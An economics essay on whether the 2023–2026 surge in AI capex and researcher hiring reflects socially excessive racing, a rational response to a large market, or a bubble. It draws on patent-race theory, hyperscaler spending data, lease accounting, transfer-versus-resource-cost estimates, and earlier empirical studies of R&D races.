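# Whether Spending on AI Computing and Researchers Shows Socially Excessive Racing

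## What would make the spending socially excessive

Between 2023 and 2026 a small group of companies multiplied their spending on artificial intelligence. Much of it is capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. The group also includes frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training a model requires specialised researchers and an enormous amount of computation, and the companies bid against each other for both.

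People commonly interpret this spending in three ways, all of which can be partly true. The companies may be in a race, each spending to get ahead of the others, so that together they spend more than is good for society. They may be responding sensibly to a market that will be very large. Or they may be in a bubble, where investment and asset prices depend on profit expectations that the available evidence does not justify.

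The social optimum is the level and timing of spending that maximises benefits minus costs for everyone, including customers and bystanders. Over-investment is spending above that level. It need not involve a mistake, and it can be profitable for every firm that takes part, so healthy profits in the AI industry would not show that the spending was socially optimal. Heavy losses would not show that a race had caused over-investment, either.

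### Why rivals can spend too much, too early

Economists worked out the core argument around 1980 in models called patent races. In these models, firms spend to be first, and the winner takes all or most of the reward, with or without an actual patent.

In the version by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each of n identical firms pays a sum x at the start. The payment buys a rate of success h(x), the firm's chance of finishing in any short stretch of time. The finishing date stays random, but more money makes an early one likelier. Whoever finishes first gets a prize worth V and the others get nothing. Write a for the combined success rate of all the rivals and r for the interest rate. The firm's expected profit is then

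V·h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

When one firm spends more, its own h rises, which raises a for every other firm and reduces their expected winnings. The firm pays for its own x but bears none of that loss, so it chooses a higher x than would a planner who counted the losses to all the firms. Loury also found that too many firms join, because newcomers ignore the harm they do to the others, which adds to the waste.

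The private value of spending exceeds its social value most when the spending buys speed. Suppose one firm would finish an invention in June, and a rival can finish it in May by spending heavily. Society gets the invention a month sooner, but the rival gets the entire prize, so it will spend up to the prize's full value to finish that month earlier.

Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changes one assumption in Loury's model: firms pay a running cost until one of them wins, on top of a fixed sum at the start. Each firm then spends more as the number of rivals grows, whereas in Loury's model each spends less, although the discovery still comes earlier because more firms are trying. In both models, every firm spends more than the optimum. This makes AI budgets harder to interpret, because AI spending takes both forms. Companies commit to data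 centres up front and keep paying salaries and electricity bills, so a company that cuts its planned spending when a rival expands could still be in a race.

Racing can also distort what firms work on. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research and development can produce more innovation than is socially optimal, and that the research markets produce may be too fast and take too little risk. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, found that competition puts too many researchers on the problems with the highest returns, and that firms tackle those problems too soon. In another article, on the timing of patents, they showed that firms afraid of being beaten may patent too early, before they have developed an invention enough.

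### The forces on each side

All of this depends on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, dropped that assumption and got the opposite result. He compared what two firms would each do alone with what they would do if they maximised their joint payoff.

With a prize of 0.23 for the winner and zero for the loser, each firm puts in effort of 0.1667, nearly double the joint optimum of 0.0853. The race lasts three years on average, while the joint optimum implies almost six. When Doraszelski lets the loser copy the winner immediately and at no cost, so that both receive 0.23, effort drops to 0.0726 and the joint optimum rises to 0.1290, so the firms invest too little. His general condition is that firms over-invest when staying in the race is worth more to a firm than the payoff from losing it. From the pair's point of view, a firm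 spends too much if its success hurts its rival and too little if its success saves the rival from doing the work, in which case both firms are tempted to wait.

Business stealing is the general name for the harm in the winner-take-all case: an investor gains profit by taking it from rivals, which is no gain to society. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) defines a business-stealing effect as one where a new entrant makes existing firms sell less. If those firms were selling above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), part of the entrant's profit is value the market already had. In the paper's example with a standard form of competition, thirteen firms enter where five would be best, though this loses only 5.2 percent of the value the market could have produced. The paper also finds an opposing effect, because a newcomer with a different product gives buyers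 variety that it cannot fully charge for. The more AI models differ in what they do well, the weaker the presumption that there are too many labs.

Two more forces, spillovers and incomplete appropriability, push investment below the social optimum. Spillovers are benefits of one firm's research that others receive without paying for them, as when a published technique or a departing employee carries knowledge to a competitor. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's social value that the innovating firms can collect as revenue, and it is usually incomplete because many customers would have paid more than the price. Bryan and Williams (2021), in their survey *Innovation*, compared these forces with racing and business stealing and concluded that theory alone cannot determine whether investment is too high or too low.

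Evidence on R&D in general suggests that firms invest too little from society's standpoint. Using data on American firms, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated that the gross social returns to R&D are at least twice the private returns, even after accounting for business stealing. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of marginal social to marginal private returns had risen from three to four. If AI companies over-invest, they are an exception. They may well be, because these estimates cover a broad set of firms, and knowledge from research can leak to the whole industry, whereas the chips in a data centre work for whoever controls them.

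### Resource cost and transfer

A company's spending is also a poor measure of what society gives up, because part of it may be a transfer, which moves money from buyer to seller without using up resources. The resource cost is the value of what the labour, materials and energy used would have produced elsewhere. If a hypothetical chip sells for $30,000 and takes $10,000 worth of engineering, silicon and electricity to make, the other $20,000 is a transfer to the chipmaker's shareholders. A bidding war that doubles a researcher's pay likewise moves money from the company's owners to the researcher. It creates no extra hours of research, though it may change where she works and what she works on.

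Transfers still matter, because people use up real resources to win them. In a second example from Mankiw and Whinston, the firms in a market form a cartel that holds total output at the monopoly level however many firms there are. One firm could supply all of it, but each new firm gets a share of the cartel's profit, so firms keep entering until setup costs have consumed the entire profit. Money that would have gone from customers to a monopolist is instead spent on redundant equipment. The case is extreme, but it shows why high eventual profits can be a reason to worry about the spending that precedes them.

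### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, total investment X creates social value A·X^β, where A is the size of the opportunity and β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly returns diminish. At β = 0.5, quadrupling investment doubles the value. Together, n equal firms collect a share θ of the social value as revenue, and each firm's part of that revenue is proportional to its spending.

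Society does best when the last dollar invested creates exactly one dollar of value:

βA·X^(β−1) = 1

Firm i, spending x_i, earns θA·x_i·X^(β−1) − x_i. It raises x_i until another dollar brings in one dollar of revenue, taking the others' spending as given:

θA·[X^(β−1) − (1−β)·x_i·X^(β−2)] = 1

Since the firms are equal, x_i = X/n, and the condition becomes

θA·X^(β−1)·[1 − (1−β)/n] = 1

Solving both conditions for X and dividing the firms' total by society's gives

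equilibrium investment / optimal investment = [θ(1 − (1−β)/n)/β]^(1/(1−β))

With four firms and β = 0.5, the firms invest about 3.1 times the optimum if they capture all the value (θ = 1) and about 0.77 times the optimum if they capture half (θ = 0.5). At θ = 4/7, they invest exactly the optimum. The number of rivals is the same in all three cases, so rivalry alone does not determine whether firms invest too much or too little.

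If A = 20 and amounts are in billions of dollars, the optimal investment is $100 billion. At θ = 1, the four firms invest $306 billion. Each firm's last dollar brings in a dollar of revenue, but only 57 cents of it is new value. The other 43 cents is revenue taken from rivals. At θ = 0.5, the firms invest $77 billion. The last dollar still takes 43 cents from rivals, but it now creates $1.14 of new value, of which the firms collect half. The other 57 cents goes to customers and other outsiders. Because this exceeds the 43 cents taken from rivals, the firms invest less than is socially optimal.

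Fewer rivals would reduce the stealing. A single firm with θ = 1 would invest the optimum, because it has nobody to steal from, while a very large number of such firms would together invest four times the optimum. With θ below 0.5, no number of rivals would push investment past the optimum. The break-even share depends heavily on β. With four firms, it is 0.25 if returns diminish fast (β = 0.2) and 0.84 if they diminish slowly (β = 0.8). A race does the most harm where extra spending adds little to the total and mainly determines who gets it.

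In *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, Chung (1996) analysed a contest in which one contender's effort enlarges the prize for the rest, and found that total effort is still excessive. That agrees with the θ = 1 case here, where all the benefit stays among the contenders. If outsiders share in the benefit, total effort may not be excessive. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017) argue that economists have tended to classify contests as either productive or unproductive, while most real competition lies somewhere between.

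If AI investment resembled the average R&D in Bloom and colleagues' data, where social returns are at least twice private ones, θ in the example would be 0.29 or less and investment would be at most a quarter of the optimum. Investment would be excessive only if AI firms kept a much larger share of the value they create, if returns diminished quickly, or both.

Spending also overstates resource use when part of it is a transfer to suppliers. Suppose suppliers charge double the resource cost of everything the firms buy, and θ is still 1. The firms then behave as they did at θ = 0.5 and use real resources worth 77, below the optimum of 100, but their accounts show spending of 153. An observer who compared that spending with the optimum would conclude that the industry was over-investing by about half, when it was using too few resources.

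### Where frontier AI departs from a patent race

The textbook race has one prize, but frontier AI probably has room for several profitable companies. That makes it at most a winner-take-most market, in which a few leaders capture most of the profit. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, accordingly models it as a contest for a few dominant positions. Having several prizes does not necessarily reduce spending. Leppala shows that in a model of contests with more than one winner, total effort is highest when about half the contestants can expect to win, so two prizes among four labs could draw out more spending than one. A smaller gap between winning and losing does reduce the pressure to spend, and Doraszelski proposes this as a remedy.

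The race also restarts with every generation of models. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that if a follower can never overtake, a small lead may be enough to make it give up, which ends the costly competition early. The competition continues if the follower can leapfrog the leader, or if information about a rival's research arrives slowly, since a follower may then get past a leader who has not noticed. AI labs seem to be in this second situation, because a lab that is behind on one generation can hope to lead on the next and can keep its training runs private until release. We should therefore expect the spending to persist. Persistent spending is weak evidence of waste, though, because each generation also serves customers for a while and gives the labs knowledge they can use on the next.

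The winning lab does not get a patent either. It can keep its methods secret, but competitors can study its products, hire its staff or publish something similar. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, push prices towards marginal cost while the costs of infrastructure, talent and computing remain enormous. In the constructed example, this is a fall in θ. Firms that expect to keep little of the value will invest too little. If they wrongly expect to keep most of it, they will invest as if in a race but earn only the revenue of a commodity business.

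Of the ways AI differs from Loury's model, the reusability of equipment most favours the companies. In the model, losers recover none of their spending, but AI chips can be put to other uses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains that the same chips serve customers, train stronger models and run safety research. A lab that loses its lead can use its chips to serve customers or rent them out. This reduces the waste from duplicated hardware, provided there is demand for the computing while the chips are still useful. It does not recover the electricity and researchers' time used in a redundant training run. The chips also have little use outside computing, so they would sell for a low price if every AI company wanted to sell at once.

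Duplication is more wasteful when the efforts are more alike. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, notes that several inventors with different ideas can raise the chance that at least one succeeds, while inventors taking the same route mostly repeat each other's work. He adds that there is little empirical work on patent races, partly because it is hard to tell in practice when firms are in one, a difficulty that applies fully to AI.

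Gan adds a cost missing from the older models by assuming that faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every lab, and that each lab counts only its own share of that risk. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. These figures do not measure how far AI spending exceeds the social optimum, because they follow from assumed inputs and his benchmark is the labs' joint interest. But if speed is dangerous, the socially best pace is slower than any comparison of revenue and construction costs would suggest. Gan also finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace under the common limit, since none could get ahead, but in practice labs publish late and leave things out.

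### What each reading predicts

The size of the spending is not enough to determine which of the three readings is correct. In the constructed example, the ratio of actual to optimal investment does not depend on A, the size of the opportunity. If A doubles, both the optimum and the firms' spending quadruple (at β = 0.5), so any excess or shortfall stays the same as a proportion of the optimum.

Profits are not enough either. The following cases are also constructed, and all have four firms, β = 0.5 and the same total investment. In the bubble case, the firms believe A is 40 when it is 20.

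| Billions of dollars | Race (A = 20, θ = 1) | Large market (A = 40, θ = 0.5) | Bubble (A = 20, believed 40, θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 306 | 306 | 306 |
| Revenue | 350 | 350 | 175 |
| Profit or loss | +44 | +44 | −131 |
| Social value created | 350 | 700 | 350 |
| Optimal investment | 100 | 400 | 100 |

Over time, revenue will show whether the spending was a bubble. It cannot distinguish a race from a large market, because the companies' accounts look identical in both cases. Yet society would want two-thirds less investment in the race and almost a third more in the large market, because the two cases differ in value that never reaches those accounts. Evidence on revenue therefore has to be combined with evidence on whether companies invest because their rivals did, and how much they will pay to be early.

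Financing is the hardest sign to interpret because races and bubbles are financed in the same ways. A company in a race has reason to borrow so that it can commit before its rivals do. It may also use circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buy from it. Races and bubbles also reinforce each other. Fortune (2026) reported a BIS warning that disappointing returns could make financing dry up suddenly and turn the boom into a long investment slump. A race can therefore end as a bubble does, even if no one held a foolish belief at the start.

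The table sets out what one would expect to see if each reading were the main explanation.

| Evidence | Race that causes over-investment | Rational response to a large market | Bubble | Where the predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions to rivals | A firm changes its plans after a rival's move, even without news about demand. It may spend more (Lee and Wilde) or less (Loury). | Firms respond to their own orders and to news about the technology. | Firms follow share prices and each other's announcements. | Budgets rise together under all three. |
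| Payment for speed | Firms pay more for an early date than the extra months of sales are worth, because they also gain position. | Firms pay up to the profit that a delay would cost them. | Firms pay heavily while money is easy and stop when it tightens. | All three produce rush orders and high prices for scarce equipment. |
| Duplication | Labs repeat similar experiments in secret, aiming at the same target. | Parallel capacity serves different customers, and research routes differ. | Builders create capacity that stands idle. | Several companies build similar data centres under all three. |
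| Pay | Bids exceed what a researcher adds to overall progress, because a hire also weakens a rival. | Pay follows what a researcher adds when working with more computing and more customers. | Pay follows company valuations, often in shares, and falls with them. | Very high pay fits all three. |
| Revenue | Revenue may cover the costs, but much of each firm's gain comes from its rivals. | Revenue covers the costs on forecasts that the evidence supports. | Revenue falls well short of what the investment needs. | A profitable race looks like a large market. Early losses fit all three. |
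| Financing | Firms use debt and circular financing to commit early. | Firms pay from existing profits, or borrow against firm orders from independent customers. | Funding depends on rising valuations and on suppliers backing their own customers. | Debt and circular financing fit both a race and a bubble. |

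## Measuring the spending and its real cost

Companies rarely report their AI spending separately, so any estimate has to start from the capital expenditure they report for the whole business. Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled the series below in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, using annual reports and forecasts for the five companies that do most of the building. The last column shows guidance, the forecasts companies give investors, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX*.

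| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast as of June | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) |

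Spending was flat until 2023. It grew by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and the June forecast implied a further 98 percent in 2026. If Oracle's $65 billion still holds, the October guidance implies that the five companies will spend $785–805 billion, a little over five times their 2022 total. The June forecast alone equals about 2.4 percent of American GDP, up from 0.6 percent in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the companies build worldwide.

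Fitzgerald counts just over $210 billion of spending by the four largest companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. To meet their guidance, companies would still have to spend much more in the fourth quarter. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta would have to raise its spending from $34.9 billion to at least $49 billion.

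TrendForce, a market research firm, adds the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five American companies. It expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Subtracting the American total from TrendForce's would give only a crude estimate of Chinese spending, because the two counts may define capex differently.

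### Why published totals differ

American accounting rules require companies to report purchases of property and equipment, but they do not define "capital expenditure". Each company decides what else to count as capital expenditure, and analysts make their own adjustments.

Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which probably explains the gap. With the lower figure, the four-company total is about $207 billion. The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft match what those companies told investors.

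Amazon's spending can also be reported in two ways. Its annual filing shows that in 2025 it bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment and received $3.5 billion from incentives and sales of such assets, for net spending of $128.3 billion. Wachter and Wachter use the larger figure, and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, uses the smaller. The planned $220 billion for 2026 is therefore an increase of 67 percent over the larger figure or 71 percent over the smaller.

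These small differences can add up. Fitzgerald calculates that spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84 percent of the four companies' spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The table gives $219 billion for the same companies. This 14 percent gap is for a past year, which requires no forecast, so the current figure is probably imprecise too.

### Leases and fiscal years

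Leases make companies' capex harder to compare than any other item does. A company that leases a data centre under a finance lease accounts for it much as if it had bought the building with a loan. Under an operating lease, the company treats the rent as a running cost, and the building never enters capex. Microsoft includes finance leases in its headline capex. Meta includes only the principal it repays on them during the year, and the cash-flow lines for Amazon and Alphabet in the table exclude them.

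Microsoft's capex for July to September 2025, including finance leases, was $34.9 billion, as Converge Digest reported. The cash line in its filing for the same quarter was $19.4 billion. Wachter and Wachter use the cash line for past years and describe it as including finance leases paid in cash. But on its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) counted finance leases separately from cash payments. It reported capex of $41 billion, finance leases of $5.6 billion and cash payments of $35.8 billion. The last two don't quite add up to the first because Microsoft doesn't always pay for equipment in the quarter it arrives. The table's Microsoft row therefore probably understates past spending relative to the October guidance, which includes finance leases.

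What counts as capex can change while the building plans stay the same. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Accounting rules treat a lease as a purchase when it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases rather than purchases. The company lowered its expected 2026 capex to about $175 billion for this reason and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. In October it cut the forecast by a further $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. A researcher looking for companies that cut back when their rivals expand could mistake either revision for such a cut.

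Fiscal years distort the growth rates for Microsoft, whose year ends in June, and Oracle, whose year ends in May. The table puts each fiscal year in the column for the calendar year in which it ends, but the 2026 columns approximate calendar years. The change from the 2025 column to the 2026 column therefore covers about 18 months for these two companies, and Microsoft's capex appears to rise by 169 percent. Its cash capex rose by 80 percent from one fiscal year to the next, from $64.6 billion to about $116 billion.

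A simple remedy is to calculate growth from only the three companies that use calendar years. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $126 billion in 2022, $113 billion in 2023, $175 billion in 2024 and $295 billion in 2025. The midpoints of their October guidance for 2026 add up to $560 billion, which is 90 percent more than in 2025 and about 4.4 times the 2022 level. This growth is still remarkable, but slower than in the five-company table.

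Leases can also make growth look too slow. Microsoft's capex, including finance leases, was $45.2 billion for July to September 2026, 30 percent more than a year before. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment grew faster because of payment timing and because finance leases made up a smaller share of capex.

### What capex includes and leaves out

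Much of the capex has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. By Fitzgerald's figures for the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, or about 65 percent (he writes 73 percent, which does not match his own figures). The rest of Amazon accounted for nearly $28 billion.

Cloud spending also mixes AI with other uses. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, Microsoft spent half of its $34.9 billion on processors for cloud customers, its own applications and its research teams, and some of that money replaced worn-out servers and networking equipment. A company that runs ordinary databases and AI models in the same buildings has no obvious way to divide the cost of the buildings between them.

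A rough estimate of AI spending counts all capex above the 2022 level of $155 billion. Subtracting that amount from the five-company totals leaves $71 billion in 2024, $226 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in the June forecast for 2026. On this measure, AI spending grows more than eightfold between 2024 and 2026, while total capex grows 3.3-fold. The method probably overstates recent AI spending, because ordinary cloud and retail investment would have grown anyway, and it assigns no AI spending to 2022. Wachter and Wachter make the opposite assumption and treat the whole $155 billion as the AI sector's starting point, though they acknowledge that it includes warehouses and offices. The true growth rate of AI spending very likely lies between the rates these two methods give.

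Capex figures also do not separate computing used to develop new models, which is where a patent race would take place, from computing that serves paying customers, which is closer to ordinary production. Without other evidence of that split, high capex does not show that research spending is high.

Some AI spending is not included in the five companies' capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four neoclouds (companies that build data centres and rent out AI computing) spent about $41 billion in 2025 and will spend about $95 billion in 2026. Under some Oracle contracts, customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment in Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its reported capex suggests. Meta owns 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and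 will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald could not tell whether Meta's capex would include even its 20 percent share.

### Counting the same computers twice

Frontier labs rent much of their computing from hyperscalers, so adding the labs' cloud bills to the hyperscalers' capex counts the same machines twice. For example, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, an average of about $6.8 billion a year. Microsoft will use that money to recover its spending on the data centres, which its capex already includes.

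Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $100, and a lab pays $150 to use them over their life. The payment covers the servers, $20 for electricity and staff, and $30 of profit. Adding capex to the cloud bill gives $250, but the cloud company has spent only $120 on inputs. The industry's total spending should therefore be measured as capex plus running costs. The cloud bill is useful for working out what a single lab pays to compete.

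Adding the capex of CoreWeave, the largest of the four neoclouds, to a hyperscaler's does not double-count anything, because a hyperscaler that rents computing from CoreWeave records the payment as an operating expense. Wachter and Wachter found that Applied Digital and Hut 8 instead lease data centres to tenants. If the tenant treats the arrangement as a finance lease, the same building can appear in both companies' figures.

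### From spending to resource cost

The corrected total still measures what buyers pay, part of which is a transfer to their suppliers' shareholders. Removing the transfer matters most for servers, which account for most of the spending. Wachter and Wachter cite estimates by Van Nieuwerburgh that one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $28 billion in computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power connections. Equipment is about two-thirds of that cost. Similarly, 65 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking.

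A supplier's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, overstates the transfer because gross profit also covers real costs. It pays for the engineers who design the next chip and provides a normal return on the money tied up in factories. Margins also overlap along the supply chain, because a chip designer's costs include the profits of the companies that make its chips and memory.

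The example below allows for both problems. Its margins are assumed to show the method, and figures from current company accounts could replace them. A buyer spends $100 on servers: $70 on AI chips, $12 on separate memory and storage, and $18 on everything else. From its $70, the chip designer pays $8 to a foundry (a factory that makes chips to order), $9 to memory makers, and $4 for packaging and other parts.

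| Dollars per $100 of servers | Revenue | Assumed gross margin | Gross profit | R&D, overheads and normal return | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip designer | 70 | 70% | 49.0 | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| Foundry | 8 | 55% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Memory and storage makers | 21 | 60% | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Other parts and assembly | 22 | 20% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Total | 121 | – | 70.4 | 22.5 | 47.9 |

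Revenue adds up to more than $100 because the chip designer passes $21 of what it receives on to other suppliers. About $70 of the buyer's $100 is gross profit for some firm, but only $48 is a transfer, and the remaining $52 is resource cost. The transfer would be about $37 if the chip designer's margin were 50 percent, and about $53 if it were 80 percent.

If servers are two-thirds of a data centre's cost and the builders earn only a normal return, about $33 of every $100 of capex is a transfer. At the $730 billion midpoint of the October guidance, the resource cost would then be about $490 billion, with a range of $465 billion to $545 billion under the two alternative margins. These figures only illustrate the scale, because they treat all capex as spending on AI data centres. Still, comparing raw capex with social benefits could overstate the cost by about half.

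The adjustment also differs between buyers. Alphabet and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, which spares them much of the markup an outside designer would charge on those chips. A billion dollars of their capex can therefore buy more silicon and labour than a billion dollars spent by a company that buys every chip at the market price, so ranking companies by capex may not rank them by the resources they use.

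### When a high price is a real cost

Subtracting all of a supplier's excess profit from AI spending understates the real cost when the product is scarce and other people want it. Suppose AI demand pushes the price of a memory module from $100 to $200, and factories cannot make more for now. Every extra module that goes into an AI server is one that another buyer gives up. That buyer would have paid at least $100 for it, but not $200. Even if the module costs only $40 to make, using it for AI therefore costs society between $100 and $200.

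Something like this seems to be happening to personal computers. On its July call, Microsoft forecast that its Windows revenue from new PCs and devices would fall by a percentage in the high teens over the fiscal year. One reason it gave was higher component costs, which make PCs more expensive. Other reasons were high inventories and weaker demand after a wave of Windows upgrades, so AI buyers did not cause the whole decline. But while memory is short, $52 is probably too low an estimate of the resource cost of $100 of servers. The error should shrink as memory makers build new factories, although the factories also use resources.

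If a chip designer could produce more chips at the same cost but keeps its price high because it has little competition, its markup is a transfer from buyers. If foundry capacity limits production, part of the markup reflects what other customers would have paid for that capacity. The designer's accounts do not show how much of the markup comes from each source, so the estimates above need a range even when the margins are exact.

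### Who receives the transfer

The transfer cancels out for the world as a whole, but it is a cost to a country that imports its servers. In the example, a country with no chip industry pays $100 for servers that take $52 of resources to produce, and the other $48 goes to shareholders abroad.

The United States is in between. If the chip designer and the makers of other parts are American, and the foundry and memory makers are foreign, about $40 of the transfer stays in the country and $8 leaves, so the national cost is about $60. Share ownership complicates this, since foreigners own shares in American chip companies and Americans own shares in foreign ones. Still, a level of spending that is worthwhile for the world could be too expensive for a country that imports the equipment and collects little of the profit.

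### Prices, quantities and capacity

When component prices rise, capital spending rises even if companies install the same number of machines. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, two gigawatts of data centres cost $82 billion. If computing equipment became a quarter more expensive, the same two gigawatts would cost $96 billion. An observer might read this 17 percent increase in spending as an escalation of the race, even though capacity had not changed.

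Some of the increase in 2026 reflects higher component prices. Meta cited them when it raised its spending guidance by $10 billion in April, along with, to a lesser extent, extra data centre costs for future years. In July, Microsoft also mentioned component prices when it reported $41 billion in capex. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the following quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that this included higher memory and storage costs.

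The race itself may contribute to the higher prices. If every company tries to build sooner and suppliers cannot expand quickly, the companies bid against each other for the same equipment. Total capacity hardly changes, and most of the extra money goes to suppliers. The immediate waste is then smaller than the budgets suggest, and it falls largely on people outside the industry who can no longer afford the components. The waste grows later if suppliers respond to high profits by building factories for demand that exists only because of the race.

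Comparing capex with physical capacity can separate the effect of prices from that of quantities, provided the capacity figure covers only what was added each year. Total capacity includes what was built in earlier years, so it can grow more slowly than capex even when prices are unchanged. For example, a company with ten gigawatts that adds two in one year and four in the next has doubled its yearly building, but its total capacity has grown by only 60 percent over the two years. Slower growth in total capacity than in capex therefore does not prove that each dollar buys less.

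Microsoft publishes enough to compare growth in the value of its computing equipment with growth in its capacity. The value of the servers, network equipment and software on its balance sheet rose from $132.8 billion in June 2025 to $190.9 billion in March 2026, an annual rate of about 62 percent. In July it said it was on track to roughly double its overall capacity in two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. Microsoft reports additions to capacity in gigawatts. If it measures overall capacity the same way, the value of equipment per gigawatt is rising by about 15 percent a year.

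Either higher component prices or better chips would produce that result. A gigawatt measures electrical power, and newer chips can do more calculations with the same power, so computing capacity may be growing much faster than 41 percent. Microsoft also reported that the servers behind Copilot, its AI assistant, were handling four times as much work per unit of equipment as at the start of the year. Improvements like that add useful capacity with little effect on capex.

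## Testing whether firms spend because their rivals do

If AI companies are in a race, a company should change its spending when a rival changes its plans, even without news about demand. Economists have looked for such reactions in other industries, and their work on drug research is the best model for a test.

### Drug companies

For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained internal data from ten large pharmaceutical companies on each research programme's investment and results, covering more than 17 years. Programme-level data matter because a drug company may compete with one rival on heart disease and another on cancer, and company totals mix the two. Cockburn and Henderson wrote that testing racing models with company totals would take "some heroic assumptions". They studied only drug discovery, the search for promising new drugs, and left out clinical trials.

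The researchers checked whether companies' investments still moved together after removing the effect of shocks common to all of them. For example, a scientific advance that makes a disease easier to treat would lead every company to invest more in treating it, even if none paid attention to its rivals.

Investment levels were only weakly correlated across companies, and the correlation did not hold up once Cockburn and Henderson controlled for technological opportunity. Changes in investment were not correlated across companies, and neither was the "news" in investment, roughly the part that past spending would not predict. A company's spending depended heavily on its past spending, which Cockburn and Henderson took as a sign that research budgets are costly to adjust.

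Cockburn and Henderson also found that companies' research was more productive when their rivals' research went well, probably because knowledge spilled over between them. In a winner-take-all race, a company's research should become less productive when a rival makes a discovery, because the discovery uses up part of the prize.

The study is good evidence against the simplest story, in which each drug company matches its rivals' research budgets. It does not show whether the companies did too much research in total, because Cockburn and Henderson had no adequate measure of the research's value to society. They also warned that the results do not rule out strategic behaviour, since racing models can produce many different spending patterns. Four pharmaceutical companies helped fund the work, which is a reason for some caution.

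### Disk drives and the human genome

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found racing behaviour among makers of computer disk drives. Lerner tested whether a firm's position relative to the leader helped explain its decision to innovate, and found that firms that trailed the leader innovated more. He added controls for technological opportunity, financing constraints and turnover among firms. The pattern was weaker where rivals probably mattered less, such as among firms that made drives for their own use.

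That last result makes the racing explanation more convincing, but trailing firms could also innovate more because they have less to lose, without being any more afraid of defeat. In a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert points out that a dominant firm often has no more reason than a newcomer to introduce a radical innovation, and sometimes less, because the innovation may replace products it already sells. In addition, Lerner measured innovation rather than spending, and a firm can innovate more without a bigger budget.

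The mapping of the human genome is a more direct example of a reaction to a rival. Doraszelski (2003) recounts in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work dramatically during 1999. The genome had not become more valuable, so the new rival is the obvious explanation. But Celera's plan may also have persuaded the project's leaders that faster sequencing was possible, in which case part of the response came from learning this rather than from rivalry.

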